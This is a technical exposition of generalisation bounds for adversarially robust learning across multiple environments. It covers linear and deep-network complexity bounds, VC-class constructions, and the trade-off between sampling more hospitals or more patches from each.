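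Their argument uses two symmetries. Flipping all the signs σ_i turns u into −u and v into −v without changing any probabilities. Replacing w with −w changes the sign of w·u and leaves ‖w‖₁ alone. So ℛ_m(Fᴮ) is the expected supremum of each of these three expressions:

$$w\cdot u-\varepsilon v\|w\|_1,\qquad -w\cdot u+\varepsilon v\|w\|_1,\qquad w\cdot u+\varepsilon v\|w\|_1.$$

An average of suprema is at least the supremum of the average. Averaging the two expressions that contain +w·u cancels the penalty and leaves ℛ_m(F). Averaging the two that contain +εv‖w‖₁ cancels the data term and leaves E sup εv‖w‖₁ = εW√d · E|v|/2. By Khintchine's inequality, E|v| is at least 1/√(2m), so c can be 1/(2√2), or about 0.35. The upper and lower bounds then differ by a factor of at most 1 + √2.

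An attack therefore never reduces the complexity of the worst margins in this class. This doesn't contradict the earlier threshold example, where an attack of radius 0.5 reduced the complexity from 3/8 to 1/4. Those figures are for 0–1 losses, and contraction gives only an upper bound on the complexity of losses.

### When the dimension disappears

The factor √d comes from a mismatch between two ways of measuring size. The class limits the Euclidean length of w, whereas an ℓ∞ attack exploits the sum of its absolute weights. Awasthi and colleagues work out the general case, where the attacker may move x by a distance of up to ε in the ℓ_r norm and the class limits the ℓ_a norm of w to W. (The ℓ_a norm is the a-th root of the sum of the a-th powers of the absolute weights.) The added term is at most

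$$\frac{\varepsilon W}{2\sqrt m}\,\max\big\{1,\;d^{\,1-1/r-1/a}\big\},$$

and their lower bound has the same form, with 2√2 in place of 2. The dimension drops out exactly when 1/r + 1/a ≥ 1.

| Attack | Limit on the weights | Factor from the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ‖w‖₂ ≤ W | √d |
| ℓ∞ | ‖w‖₁ ≤ W | 1 |
| ℓ₂ | ‖w‖₂ ≤ W | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | largest weight ≤ W | d |

Awasthi and colleagues conclude that someone who expects an ℓ∞ attack should limit ‖w‖₁. This makes the added term independent of d, but it also shrinks the class. A vector with d equal weights and Euclidean length 1 has ‖w‖₁ = √d, so a class that still contains it needs a limit of W = √d, and the added term again has a factor of √d. The advice therefore helps when a few coordinates are enough for good predictions.

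Yin and colleagues tested both predictions on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained linear classifiers under attack on random sets of 1,000 images. A heavier penalty on the sum of absolute weights reduced the gap between training and test error under attack, and a similar penalty did the same for a four-layer network. To vary the dimension, they shrank the images to 196 pixels or expanded them to 3,136, adjusting the pixel values so that each image kept its Euclidean length. The gap widened as the dimension grew.

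### The cost at each level of sampling

For an MNIST image, d = 784 and √d = 28. With ε = 0.1 and W = 1, Yin and colleagues' added term is 2.8/√m. For five environments of 2,000 examples each, the term is about 1.25 if m counts environments (m = 5) and 0.028 if m counts examples (m = 10,000). The sharper constant halves these values to about 0.63 and 0.014.

So the attack adds about 45 times (√2,000) as much to the complexity at the environment level as at the example level. The ordinary complexity of linear classifiers also shrinks like 1/√m, so the attack's share of the total can be about the same at both levels.

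The theorem doubles each complexity, and contraction divides it by γ. With γ = 1 and the sharper constant, the attack adds about 1.25 to the bound on the environment-level term. The complexity of a class of losses between 0 and 1 never exceeds 1/2, so the true value of the entire term is at most 1. Reducing the attack's addition to 0.1 takes 784 environments, or four times as many at a margin of γ = 0.5.

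For the worst margins of linear functions, an attack raises the Rademacher complexity but leaves the gap between the training average and the true average exactly as it was. The penalty ε‖w‖₁ is the same for every example, so it cancels when we subtract one average from the other. The complexity rises only because m random signs rarely sum to zero. Yin and colleagues treat their lower bound as evidence that robust generalisation is hard, because Rademacher complexity usually matches the rate of uniform convergence up to a constant, but these margins are an exception.

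The cancellation is no longer exact once the ramp loss is applied, but the dependence on dimension still has a ceiling. Suppose every training input has Euclidean length at most ρ. No margin exceeds Wρ before the attack, so a penalty of Wρ already raises every loss to 1, and a larger penalty changes nothing. We can therefore replace ε‖w‖₁ with the smaller of ε‖w‖₁ and Wρ without altering a single loss. The derivation above then gives

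$$\mathcal{R}_m(G)\le\frac{W}{\gamma\sqrt m}\Big(\rho+\tfrac12\min\{\varepsilon\sqrt d,\;\rho\}\Big).$$

Without an attack, the same argument gives Wρ/(γ√m), so an ℓ∞ attack raises this upper bound by at most half, however large d is. The lower bound of Yin and colleagues shows that worst margins depend on the dimension, but it doesn't show the same for robust losses. Their experiment with resized images is consistent with the upper bound as long as ε√d stays below ρ.

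In some problems, robustness does need more labelled data. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, restate a result by Schmidt and colleagues about two classes with Gaussian inputs centred at θ and −θ, where θ has length √d. One labelled example is enough for an ordinary error of at most 1 per cent, even when the noise in each coordinate is of order d^{1/4}. Under an ℓ∞ attack, any algorithm with fewer than about ε²√d/log d labelled examples has an expected error close to one half. The inputs in this problem have length of order d^{3/4}, so ρ grows with the dimension and the effect is consistent with the ceiling above.

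Zhai and colleagues show that unlabelled inputs can replace the extra labelled examples that robust learning needs. In the Gaussian problem, one labelled example and a number of unlabelled examples proportional to d suffice for a robust error of at most 1 per cent when ε ≤ 1/2. More generally, a prediction is wrong under attack only if it was already wrong or the attack changes it. The robust error is therefore at most the ordinary error plus the probability that an attack changes the prediction, which can be estimated without labels. The same inequality holds on average over environments. For tumour detection, unlabelled slides from many more hospitals could help estimate the attack's effect at the environment level. Estimating that effect uniformly over the whole class still requires a separate complexity bound.

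### Neural networks: bounding a substitute loss

We can write down the worst perturbation for a linear function, but nobody has a usable formula for a deep network, and the usual proofs fail without one. These proofs work through the network layer by layer, treating the outputs of earlier layers on the training data as fixed inputs to the next. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* that these inputs are no longer fixed under attack. The worst input for the first three layers alone generally differs from the worst input for a four-layer network, so a bound for three layers doesn't lead to one for four.

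*Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (Khim and Loh, 2018) lets the attacker choose a separate perturbation for each path through the network, which makes the worst-case loss easier to analyse. Three hidden layers of 100 units contain a million paths. This attacker is stronger than the real one, so the resulting risk is an upper limit on the true adversarial risk. The attack then adds a term of order 1/√m to the known bounds. But *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Mustafa, Lei and Kloft, 2022) points out that the gap between the upper limit and the true risk can grow exponentially with depth.

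For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues instead replace the attacker's problem with a semidefinite programme, a type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve efficiently. Its optimal value is never below the true worst case. The attack adds 2εb₁b₂/(γ√m) to their bound on the robust error, where b₁ is the sum of absolute weights in the first layer and b₂ is a norm of the second. The dimension appears only in logarithms, for the same reason as in the linear case with a limit on ‖w‖₁.

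Xiao and Sun object that such results don't bound the gap between robust training error and robust test error. They are right, but Zou and Liu's theorem still gives a valid guarantee if we replace the true loss, in both the training error and the complexities, with a substitute that is never below it. Gao and Wang's substitute doesn't meet this condition because it uses a single gradient step, which can miss the worst input, so it can fall below the true loss.

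### Neural networks: covering the robust loss itself

Other proofs keep the true worst-case loss and count how many essentially different functions the class contains. A *cover* at scale ζ is a finite set of functions such that every function in the class is within ζ of some function in the set on the sample. The *covering number* is the size of the smallest such set. Dudley's integral inequality uses covering numbers at all scales to bound Rademacher complexity.

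Mustafa and colleagues use the fact that if two functions differ by at most ζ at every permitted perturbation, their maxima also differ by at most ζ. To cover the adversarial losses, it is therefore enough to cover the ordinary losses on all perturbed versions of the training data. There are infinitely many of these versions, but a fine grid of them is enough if the loss changes gradually with the perturbation. With ten grid values per pixel, an MNIST image has 10⁷⁸⁴ perturbed versions, but the bound depends on the square root of the logarithm of this number, which is about 42. In general, the grid multiplies the bound by a factor of order √d, where d is the input dimension.

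This method does not require a formula for the attack, and it also applies to perturbations other than added noise. For rotations and other linear distortions of an image, four numbers describe the perturbation, so the grid has four dimensions rather than 784. The resulting bounds depend on d and the number of classes K only through logarithms, whereas the bound of Yin and colleagues for linear classifiers grows like K^{3/2}.

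Xiao and colleagues avoid the grid. When they compare two networks on one example, they evaluate both at a single perturbed input, such as the worst input for whichever network has the larger robust loss. The difference between the robust losses is at most the difference between the ordinary losses at that input. Since the input depends on the pair of networks, they cover the weight matrices rather than the outputs. For an attack of Euclidean radius ε, with J layers, at most q units in any layer and weight matrices of Frobenius norm at most M_j (the square root of the sum of squared weights), their bound is of order

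$$\frac{(\rho+\varepsilon)\,q\,\sqrt{J\log J}\;\prod_{j=1}^{J}M_j}{\sqrt m}.$$

The factor q comes from the roughly q² weights in each layer. In their experiments, networks with larger weight norms tended to have larger gaps between robust training and test performance.

Xiao and Sun later reduced the dependence on width to a logarithm. Their covers of each layer's weights work for every perturbed input simultaneously, so it no longer matters that the worst input depends on the network. Let s_j be the largest factor by which layer j can stretch a vector (its spectral norm) and a_j the sum of its absolute weights. Up to logarithms and constants, their bound is

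$$\frac{\tilde\rho\,\prod_{j=1}^{J}s_j}{\gamma\sqrt m}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{J}(a_j/s_j)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2},$$

where ρ̃ is the largest Euclidean length of a *perturbed* input. For a Euclidean attack ρ̃ is at most ρ + ε, and for an ℓ∞ attack at most ρ + ε√d. Replacing ρ̃ with ρ gives the best known bound of this type without an attack.

The table compares the methods for a Euclidean attack and omits logarithmic factors. For an ℓ∞ attack on the deep networks in the first three rows, ε becomes ε√d. The powers of J in the grid and uniform-cover rows hold when all layers have similar norms.

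| Method | Depth | Width | Radius and dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers of the weights | √J × product of Frobenius norms | q | ρ + ε |
| Grid of perturbations | J^{3/2} × product of spectral norms | only in logarithms | √d (ρ + ε) |
| Uniform covers | J^{3/2} × product of spectral norms | only in logarithms | ρ + ε |
| Direct bound, one hidden layer | does not apply | √q | √d (ρ + ε) |

The last row is a bound by Awasthi and colleagues. Width does not appear in two of the rows, partly because of notation. It can still enter through a_j, the sum of absolute weights, which is q times the Frobenius norm for a q × q matrix whose weights all have the same absolute value.

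None of these bounds gives a useful number for a typical deep network. If ten layers each have a spectral norm of 2, the product is 1,024. Dividing by the square root of Camelyon17's 302,436 training patches gives 1.9, before multiplying by the length of the inputs or the sum over layers. With only one patch from each of three hospitals, the result is 591. The bounds are more useful for comparing learning with and without an attack. Xiao and Sun conclude that the two have nearly identical complexity, but matching upper bounds don't establish this, since either could be far above the true complexity. The fall from 96 to 47 per cent on CIFAR-10 suggests that the actual gaps differ considerably.

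### Faster rates and unfolding networks

Mustafa and colleagues also show that a bound can shrink like 1/m, up to logarithms, instead of 1/√m, when the loss is a smooth version of the ramp loss and the robust training error is zero. The theorem concerns a single distribution, but we can apply it to sampled environments by taking one example from each. This gives t independent draws from the overall population of hospitals, and the adversarial error on that population is the average adversarial risk. The bound therefore holds with m = t, but it ignores all other examples. The 1/m term is roughly the square of the 1/√m term times a large constant, so it only helps once the 1/√m term is well below 1.

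Kouni (2025), in *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks*, obtains a much weaker dependence on depth and radius for *unfolding networks*. These networks reconstruct a signal, such as a medical image, from incomplete and noisy measurements, and each layer carries out one step of an optimisation algorithm. All layers share one weight matrix with N rows. For J layers, Kouni's bound grows as √(N J log(1+ε)/m), whereas earlier bounds grow with ε times a product of J norms.

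Several differences make this comparison uneven. Kouni's attacker takes a single gradient step of Euclidean length ε and may miss the worst perturbation. The proof assumes that the gradient never becomes too small. The full theorem contains the square root of the number of weights, which norm-based bounds are designed to avoid. Counting weights places the network's sensitivity inside a logarithm in the bound, so exponential growth with depth becomes √J. The short formula, unlike the full theorem, cannot hold for very small ε, because it would give zero generalisation error without an attack.

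Kouni measured the gap between training and test error for ten-layer networks as ε rose from 0.01 to 1. The gap grew about sixfold on CIFAR-10 and 27-fold on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, while √log(1+ε) grew about eightfold. The gap therefore grew much more slowly than ε, which rose a hundredfold, but the formula doesn't predict its growth closely.

### A simple class with an unlearnable robust loss

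The bounds for networks all assume limits on the weights. Without them, an attack can turn one of the simplest possible classes into one with maximal complexity. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) prove this in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, using a construction based on the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. Without an attack, a finite VC dimension guarantees uniform convergence, so minimising the training error is enough to learn the class.

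Let x₁, …, x_M be inputs with true label +1 whose perturbation sets B(x_i) don't overlap. For each string b of M zeros and ones, let h_b be a hypothesis that predicts −1 at exactly one point in B(x_i) for each i with b_i = 1, and +1 everywhere else. No two hypotheses share a point where they predict −1, and none of these points is one of the inputs x₁, …, x_M.

With M = 3, there are eight hypotheses and 12 private points. For example, the hypothesis for the string 101 predicts −1 at one point near x₁ and one near x₃, so an attacker can fool it on x₁ and x₃ but not on x₂.

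The VC dimension of this class is at most 1, because no two points can receive all four possible labellings. If two points belong to the same hypothesis, every hypothesis gives them equal labels. If they belong to different hypotheses, no hypothesis labels both −1. A point that belongs to no hypothesis always has the label +1. Yet h_b has a robust loss of 1 on x_i exactly when b_i = 1, so the robust losses on the M inputs form every pattern of zeros and ones. Their Rademacher complexity on these inputs is therefore 1/2, the highest possible value. Without the attack, every hypothesis is correct on all M inputs, so the complexity is zero.

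If M is far larger than tn, a random training set will contain hardly any repeated inputs. Then ℛ_t(G) and ℛ_tn(G) are both close to 1/2, and the complexity terms in Zou and Liu's bound total about 2. For any fixed M, enough data would bring ℛ_tn(G) down. Montasser and colleagues therefore combine such classes for all sample sizes into one class, still with VC dimension at most 1, for which no amount of data is enough.

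AERM fails on this class, as does every other method that must choose a hypothesis from it. Suppose we take 3m inputs and keep only the hypotheses that are vulnerable on exactly m of them. We then pick one of these hypotheses at random and draw the data only from the 2m inputs on which it is robust. A learner with m examples has seen at most m inputs and cannot tell which of the others can occur. Whichever hypothesis it chooses from the class, its expected robust error is at least 1/4, although the class contains a hypothesis with zero robust error. Montasser and colleagues deduce that the robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

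An attack can also make learning easier. Let the class contain every possible function and let the attacker replace any input with any other. Without an attack, the complexity is 1/2 on any set of distinct inputs. Under attack, every non-constant function misclassifies every example, so only the two constant functions can do better, and the complexity shrinks like 1/√m.

### What restores learnability

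Limiting the attacker to k choices per input restores uniform convergence. The labels at mk points determine all the robust 0–1 losses on m examples, and a class of VC dimension V can label those points in at most (emk/V)^V ways when mk ≥ V. A standard bound for finite classes then gives

$$\mathcal{R}_m(G)\le\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(emk/V)}{m}}.$$

With V = 10 and m = 10,000, allowing 100 perturbations instead of none raises this bound from 0.13 to 0.16. With five examples, neither bound improves on the trivial limit of 1/2. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) extends the logarithmic dependence on k to attackers who choose among k probability distributions, such as different kinds of random noise.

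In the construction by Montasser and colleagues, each perturbation set contains 2^{M−1} private points, so ln k grows in proportion to M. Perturbation sets for digital images are also finite. An attacker who can shift each of the d colour values by up to four steps has at most nine options per value, or 9^d in all, so the complexity bound grows like √(Vd/m). Uniform convergence therefore holds whenever V is finite, but it may require a number of examples proportional to d.

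For unlimited attackers, Montasser and colleagues let the learner output a predictor outside the hypothesis class. In the construction with 3m inputs, at most one hypothesis predicts −1 at any point, so a majority vote of any three hypotheses predicts +1 everywhere and has no robust error. Their general method runs AERM on many small subsets of the training data and combines the resulting predictors in a vote. A boosting algorithm gives more weight to perturbed examples that the current vote gets wrong, until the vote is correct on every permitted perturbation of every training example. A small number of training examples determines the final vote, so its generalisation can be proved without using uniform convergence.

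When some hypothesis in the class has no robust error, achieving a robust error of α takes at most on the order of V V*/α examples, up to logarithms. Here V* is the dual VC dimension, which can be almost as large as 2^{V+1} but is proportional to V for linear classifiers. The method also works when every hypothesis has some robust error, with 1/α² in place of 1/α. It bounds average adversarial risk when applied to one example from each environment, even for classes on which ℛ_t(G) never falls, but the number of environments needed may be exponential in V.

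## More environments or more examples from each

A team with the budget to label 10,000 tissue patches could take 1,000 from each of ten hospitals or ten from each of 1,000 hospitals. In Zou and Liu's bound, this choice affects only the environment-level terms. With U = 1 and δ = 0.05, the environment-level confidence term is about 1.40 for ten hospitals, 0.44 for 100 and 0.14 for 1,000, while the example-level term is about 0.04 in all three cases.

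If patches cost the same wherever they come from, the bound is therefore smallest when every patch comes from a different hospital. But the bound is only an upper limit and might be far above the true value. To see whether a shortage of environments really hurts performance this much, it helps to have a quantity we can calculate exactly.

### An exact calculation for one hypothesis

Fix a hypothesis h before seeing any data. Let σ_b² be the variance of its adversarial error *between* environments, and let σ_w² be the variance of its worst-case loss *within* an environment, averaged over the prior. Once we know which environments came up, the training error has mean L̄ᴮ(h), the average adversarial error over those t environments. The law of total variance splits the variance of the training error into the variance of this mean and the average variance around it:

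$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat L^B(h)\big]=\mathrm{Var}\big[\bar L^B(h)\big]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat L^B(h)\,\big|\,D_1,\dots,D_t\big]\Big]=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{t}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{tn}.$$

The first term is a floor. It doesn't contain n, so it remains however many examples we take from each environment.

Suppose σ_b = 0.05 and σ_w = 0.45. For the 0–1 loss, the two variances add up to L(1 − L), where L is the average adversarial risk. These values therefore describe a classifier whose error under attack is about 29 per cent on average and typically varies by five percentage points from one hospital to the next.

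| Environments | Examples in each | Environment-level confidence term | Standard deviation of the training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.40 | 0.0164 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.44 | 0.0067 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.0048 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.0045 |

With ten hospitals, unlimited patches would reduce the standard deviation only from 0.0164 to 0.0158. The 10,000 patches give about the same standard deviation as one patch from each of 760 hospitals.

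So the floor exists, but in this example it is about a hundredth of the term in the bound. The bound's term is larger partly because the bound covers every hypothesis at once and has to hold with 95 per cent probability. It also has to hold for every prior, including one under which h is always right in half of all environments and always wrong in the other half. Under that prior, σ_b = 0.5 and σ_w = 0, so the standard deviation with ten environments is 0.16 and a second example from the same environment adds no information about h's error.

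The table also shows diminishing returns from adding hospitals, which the bound does not reflect. Going from 100 to 1,000 hospitals cuts the confidence term by a factor of three but the standard deviation by less than a third. When n is below σ_w²/σ_b², which is 81 here, most of the variance comes from individual patches rather than hospitals.

### When a new environment costs more than a new example

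In practice a new hospital usually costs more than another patch from an old one, since someone has to negotiate access and set up the data transfer. Let c_env be the cost of adding an environment and c_ex the cost of adding an example. A budget of K then pays for t = K/(c_env + n c_ex) environments, and the variance becomes

$$\frac1K\Big(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}\Big)\big(c_{env}+n\,c_{ex}\big)=\frac1K\Big(\sigma_b^2c_{env}+\sigma_w^2c_{ex}+n\,\sigma_b^2c_{ex}+\frac{\sigma_w^2c_{env}}{n}\Big).$$

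Only the last two terms depend on n. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$n^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_{env}\,\sigma_w^2}{c_{ex}\,\sigma_b^2}}.$$

If a hospital costs 100 times as much as a patch, the best n is 10 × 0.45/0.05 = 90 patches per hospital. This doesn't depend on the budget, so a team with more money should add hospitals and keep taking 90 patches from each. On the same budget, taking 45 or 180 patches per hospital raises the variance by only about 12 per cent, but taking one makes it 23 times as large.

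We can minimise Zou and Liu's bound on the same budget. If the complexity on m examples is proportional to 1/√m, every term is a constant times 1/√t or 1/√(tn), with the same constants at both levels. The bound is then smallest at n = (c_env/c_ex)^{2/3}, or about 22 for a cost ratio of 100. The variances don't appear in this formula because the bound allows equally for differences between environments and between examples. For the classifier above, choosing n this way gives a variance about 60 per cent higher than the minimum.

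An attack can change the best n considerably. Suppose a classifier's ordinary error is 5 per cent and varies by one percentage point between hospitals, while its adversarial error is 45 per cent and varies by 15 points. At the same cost ratio, the best n is about 218 for measuring the ordinary error and 32 for the adversarial error.

Survey statisticians have long faced the same choice between sampling more villages (environments) and more households (examples) from each. Pettersson and Sisouphanthong, in *Cost model for an income and expenditure survey*, apply the formula, which they credit to Kish, to a survey in Laos that covered 15 households in each of 540 villages. They write the variance ratio as σ_w²/σ_b² = (1 − ρ)/ρ, where ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²) is the rate of homogeneity. Each rural village added 149 dollars to the cost and each household 24 dollars. This cost ratio is unusually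 low because interviewers stayed in each village for a month to help households keep spending diaries. For ρ = 0.05, the best number of rural households per village was 11, and the actual 15 was 98 per cent as efficient. For ρ = 0.25, the best number was 4, and 15 was 70 per cent as efficient.

Pettersson and Sisouphanthong warn that each survey question has its own ρ, so no single number of households suits them all. The same problem arises with hypotheses, because each has its own σ_b and σ_w and a learner has to compare many of them. The formula is therefore most reliable for designing a test set, where the hypothesis is already fixed, and is a rough guide for a training set.

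### Studies of how to divide data between tasks

Learning may need a different split between the number of environments and the number of examples from each. Cioba, Bromberg and colleagues (2021) studied this in *How to Distribute Data across Tasks for Meta-learning?* for MAML, a method that looks for initial model weights that a few training steps can adapt to a new task. They fixed the total number of labels and added no penalty for using more tasks.

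They first analysed linear regression, with a different weight vector for each task. For large budgets, the best number of training examples per task doesn't depend on the budget. For small training steps it is approximately

$$n^*\approx\Big[2\Big(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda^2\nu^2}\Big)\Big]^{1/3}(\lambda^2\eta)^{4/3}\,d,$$

where d is the number of input coordinates, σ the noise in the labels, λ the spread of the inputs, η the size of the training step and ν the typical distance of a task's weight vector from the average one. Noisier labels favour more examples per task, and larger differences between tasks favour more tasks. The cost formula has the same two tendencies, though with a square root instead of a cube root.

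Cioba and colleagues used two datasets of small photographs, with five classes to tell apart in each task. As the budget grew, the best number of images per class settled at about seven on CIFAR-FS (35 per task) and ten on mini-ImageNet (50 per task). Accuracy changed little near the optimum. The best number rose when they corrupted a fifth of the labels in every task. When they mixed clean and corrupted tasks, giving more images to the clean ones worked slightly better.

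If a new task added no overhead beyond its examples, the variance formula would have given one example per task. MAML needs more examples per task because it adapts the model to each task using that task's own labels, which is hard to do with a single example. Zou and Liu's learner doesn't adapt, so the figures of 35 and 50 shouldn't be applied to it.

*LEADS* (Yin, Ayed and colleagues, 2021) concludes that, for a fixed total number of examples, more environments make learning easier, but its bound implies the opposite. The paper models physical systems, such as populations of predators and prey, as the sum of a component common to all environments and one specific to each. Ignoring constants, the bound requires A/t + B examples from each of t environments, where A measures the richness of the shared component and B that of the specific components. The total is then A + Bt, which rises with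 t. In comparing t environments with t/b, the paper multiplies the requirement per environment by t in both cases, when it should use t/b in the second. The experiments may still favour more environments, as the paper reports, but this bound doesn't explain why. The bound also applies to the average error on the training environments rather than on new ones.

### Where the central bound is loose

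If all hospitals are identical, the gap between the average adversarial risk and the average error over the sampled hospitals is zero, even for t = 1. We then have tn independent examples from one distribution, and an ordinary bound for 10,000 of them has a confidence term of 0.04. Zou and Liu's theorem still adds 2ℛ_t(G) and, for ten hospitals, the confidence term of 1.40.

The complexity term is too large mainly because the proof replaces each environment with a single example. Linear functions show how large this effect can be. Without the attack, their margins are y w·x, with ‖w‖₂ at most W. The average margin over environment i is w·m_i, where m_i is the mean of yx in that environment. The complexity over t whole environments is at most W/√t times the root-mean-square length of the vectors m_i. With single examples, the bound uses the lengths of the inputs instead. If each mean has length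 1 and each of 784 coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.5 within an environment, a typical input has length √(1 + 784 × 0.25) ≈ 14. Using single examples then makes the bound about 14 times larger, purely because of noise that averages out within an environment.

Measuring complexity on the environment risks themselves avoids this, but those risks are unknown. A practical compromise is to use each environment's average over its n training examples:

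$$\bar{\mathcal R}_t=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h}\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sigma_i\,\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}g_h(z_{ij})\Big],$$

where z_ij is the j-th example from environment i and g_h its worst-case loss. There is now one coin toss per hospital, and all patches from that hospital share its sign. By Jensen's inequality, this quantity is on average never larger than ℛ_t(G) and never smaller than the complexity on the environment risks. It can replace ℛ_t(G) in the theorem, with the same confidence terms. To match the signs perfectly, a class must contain a hypothesis that fails on every patch from some hospitals and succeeds on every patch from the others. That is much harder than doing so on one patch from each. Still, a network large enough to produce any pattern of robust losses on the whole training set would keep the maximum complexity of 1/2.

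Even the complexity on environment risks isn't zero when all hospitals are identical. Each hypothesis then has the same risk everywhere, but ten random signs rarely sum to zero. If the risks in the class range from 0 to 1, the complexity for ten hospitals is 0.12. To remove this remainder, we can subtract the average adversarial risk of h from each environment risk before multiplying by the signs. The symmetrisation argument still works because the subtracted average cancels when we take the difference between two sets of environments.

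The confidence term needs a separate repair. Let Δ be the largest difference in adversarial error that any hypothesis can have between two environments from the prior. Replacing one environment then has an effect of at most Δ/t, rather than the U/t in the proof. Putting both changes together, we get

$$L^B_p(h)\le\hat L^B(h)+2\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal D_t]+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2t}}+2\mathcal R_{tn}(G)+3U\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2tn}},$$

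where 𝒟_t is the complexity of the environment risks after the subtraction. Both environment-level terms are zero when the hospitals are identical. With Δ = 0.2 and ten hospitals, the confidence term is 0.09 instead of 1.40. The catch is that Δ describes the whole prior, including hospitals that nobody has sampled, so it has to come from an assumption.

### Using the geometry of the space of environments

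Wang and colleagues use geometry to bound Δ for learning without an attack. An encoder network maps each input to a point in a representation space, so each environment becomes a distribution over points. They measure the distance between two environments with the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

Their argument has four steps. First, under their assumptions about the loss, the error of a hypothesis differs between two environments by at most the Wasserstein distance between them. Second, this distance is at most the sum of the distances from each environment to the average environment ν. Third, if the curvature of the space, in a sense that takes ν into account, is at least K > 0, a theorem by Lott and Villani limits the distance from D to ν to √(2H/K), where H is the relative entropy of D with respect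 to ν. Finally, H is at most ln C, where C is the largest value over environments of

$$\int\Big(\frac{dD}{d\nu}\Big)^2 d\nu .$$

Wang and colleagues then replace ln C with its upper bound C − 1, which gives Δ ≤ 2√(2(C − 1)/K). Keeping ln C would give the tighter bound Δ ≤ 2√(2 ln C/K).

As an extreme case, suppose there are k equally likely hospitals and the encoder keeps their patches completely separate, for example because it preserves the stain. Each hospital's density divided by the average density is k on its own patches and zero elsewhere, so C = k. With five hospitals, C − 1 is 4 and ln C is about 1.6. With infinitely many perfectly distinguishable hospitals, C is infinite and the bound is vacuous. The bound is useful only when the encoder removes most of the differences between hospitals.

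The full bound measures complexity on environment risks, which avoids the replacement by single examples, but it is weaker than Zou and Liu's at the example level. The proof bounds the gap in each environment separately, as if a different hypothesis could be the worst one in each, so the example-level terms shrink with n rather than tn. With 1,000 environments of ten examples each and a total failure probability of 0.05, the example-level confidence term is about 1.47, compared with 0.04 in Zou and Liu's theorem. For a fixed total of 10,000 examples, the bound therefore penalises small n because of the proof, not the learning problem. The average of the separate gaps depends on tn independent examples, so McDiarmid's inequality would give a confidence term that shrinks with tn.

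The theorem's assumptions are demanding. All environments must share one labelling rule on the representation space. The loss must be bounded, satisfy the triangle inequality and change gradually with distance in that space. The curvature must be positive everywhere. The theorem also treats the encoder as given, although engineers normally train it on the same data. An attacker changes the input before it reaches the encoder, so two images with the same representation may have different representations after the attack. The robust loss is then not a function of the representation, and the first step of the argument fails.

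To test the role of curvature, Wang and colleagues trained networks whose representations lay on a mixture of spheres with a common radius R. The curvature of each sphere is 1/R², so smaller spheres are more curved. They used three image collections, including PACS, which contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. They trained on all styles but one and tested on the other. In most cases, the error on the new style was lower when the spheres were smaller. When the test style was photographs, the error was low at every radius and had no clear relation to curvature.

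This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for curvature as the cause. Shrinking a sphere also shrinks all distances on it, so a classifier whose output changes at a limited rate can vary less across the sphere. This limits the classifier's capacity, which would reduce overfitting even if curvature had no effect. Wang and colleagues introduced several spheres because a single small one had too little capacity to train well. Moreover, if the spheres don't touch, no path within the space connects them and the curvature condition fails.

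A second experiment varied the number of training styles from one to three, and added a case with six artificial styles made by mixing features of the real ones. The gap between test and training error usually shrank with more styles, but it fluctuated when photographs were the test style in PACS, and the effect was weaker for clip art in another collection. Each added style presumably brought its own images, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefits of more environments and more data.

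### Kernel bounds, where the number of examples matters more

Few examples per environment are a serious handicap when the predictor tries to adapt to each environment. Blanchard and colleagues analyse a predictor of this kind, which adjusts to unlabelled inputs as in the flow cytometry study. It is a *kernel method*, which means that it predicts from a measure of similarity between new and old data, in this case similarity of both the inputs and the environments they come from. For a common choice of kernel, and up to constants, the gap between training error and risk is at most

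$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(t/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt t}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{t}}.$$

The first term shrinks as n grows, but not as t grows. Each environment's input distribution is described to the predictor only by n sampled inputs, which gives an error of order 1/√n. Adding environments doesn't make the description of any one of them more accurate. The logarithm of t appears because the proof bounds this error in all t environments simultaneously.

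For a fixed total number of examples, this bound is smallest when t and n are roughly equal, ignoring logarithmic factors. Both parts are then of order (tn)^{−1/4}, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as many examples. If the kernel ignores differences between environments, the predictor no longer adapts, the first term disappears and only the 1/√t terms remain. Adaptation therefore requires more examples, but it allows a richer class of predictors that may contain a better one. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, with suitable kernels, the method approaches the best possible adaptive predictor as t and n both grow, if t grows faster than ln n and no faster than some power of n.

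Their definition of risk assumes that the predictor knows the new environment's input distribution exactly. If a hospital supplied only a few unlabelled patches, estimating the distribution from them would add an error that the bound doesn't cover. The bound doesn't cover attacks either. An attacker who altered many patches would change both the input under test and the predictor's estimate of the hospital's input distribution.

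Deshmukh, Lei and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalization Error Bound for Multi-class Domain Generalization*, extend the analysis from two classes to c. Their term in n is essentially the same. For the usual constraint on the size of the predictor, the main term in t is proportional to

$$\frac{54\,\big(1+\ln^{3/2}(\sqrt2\,c\,t)\big)}{\sqrt t}.$$

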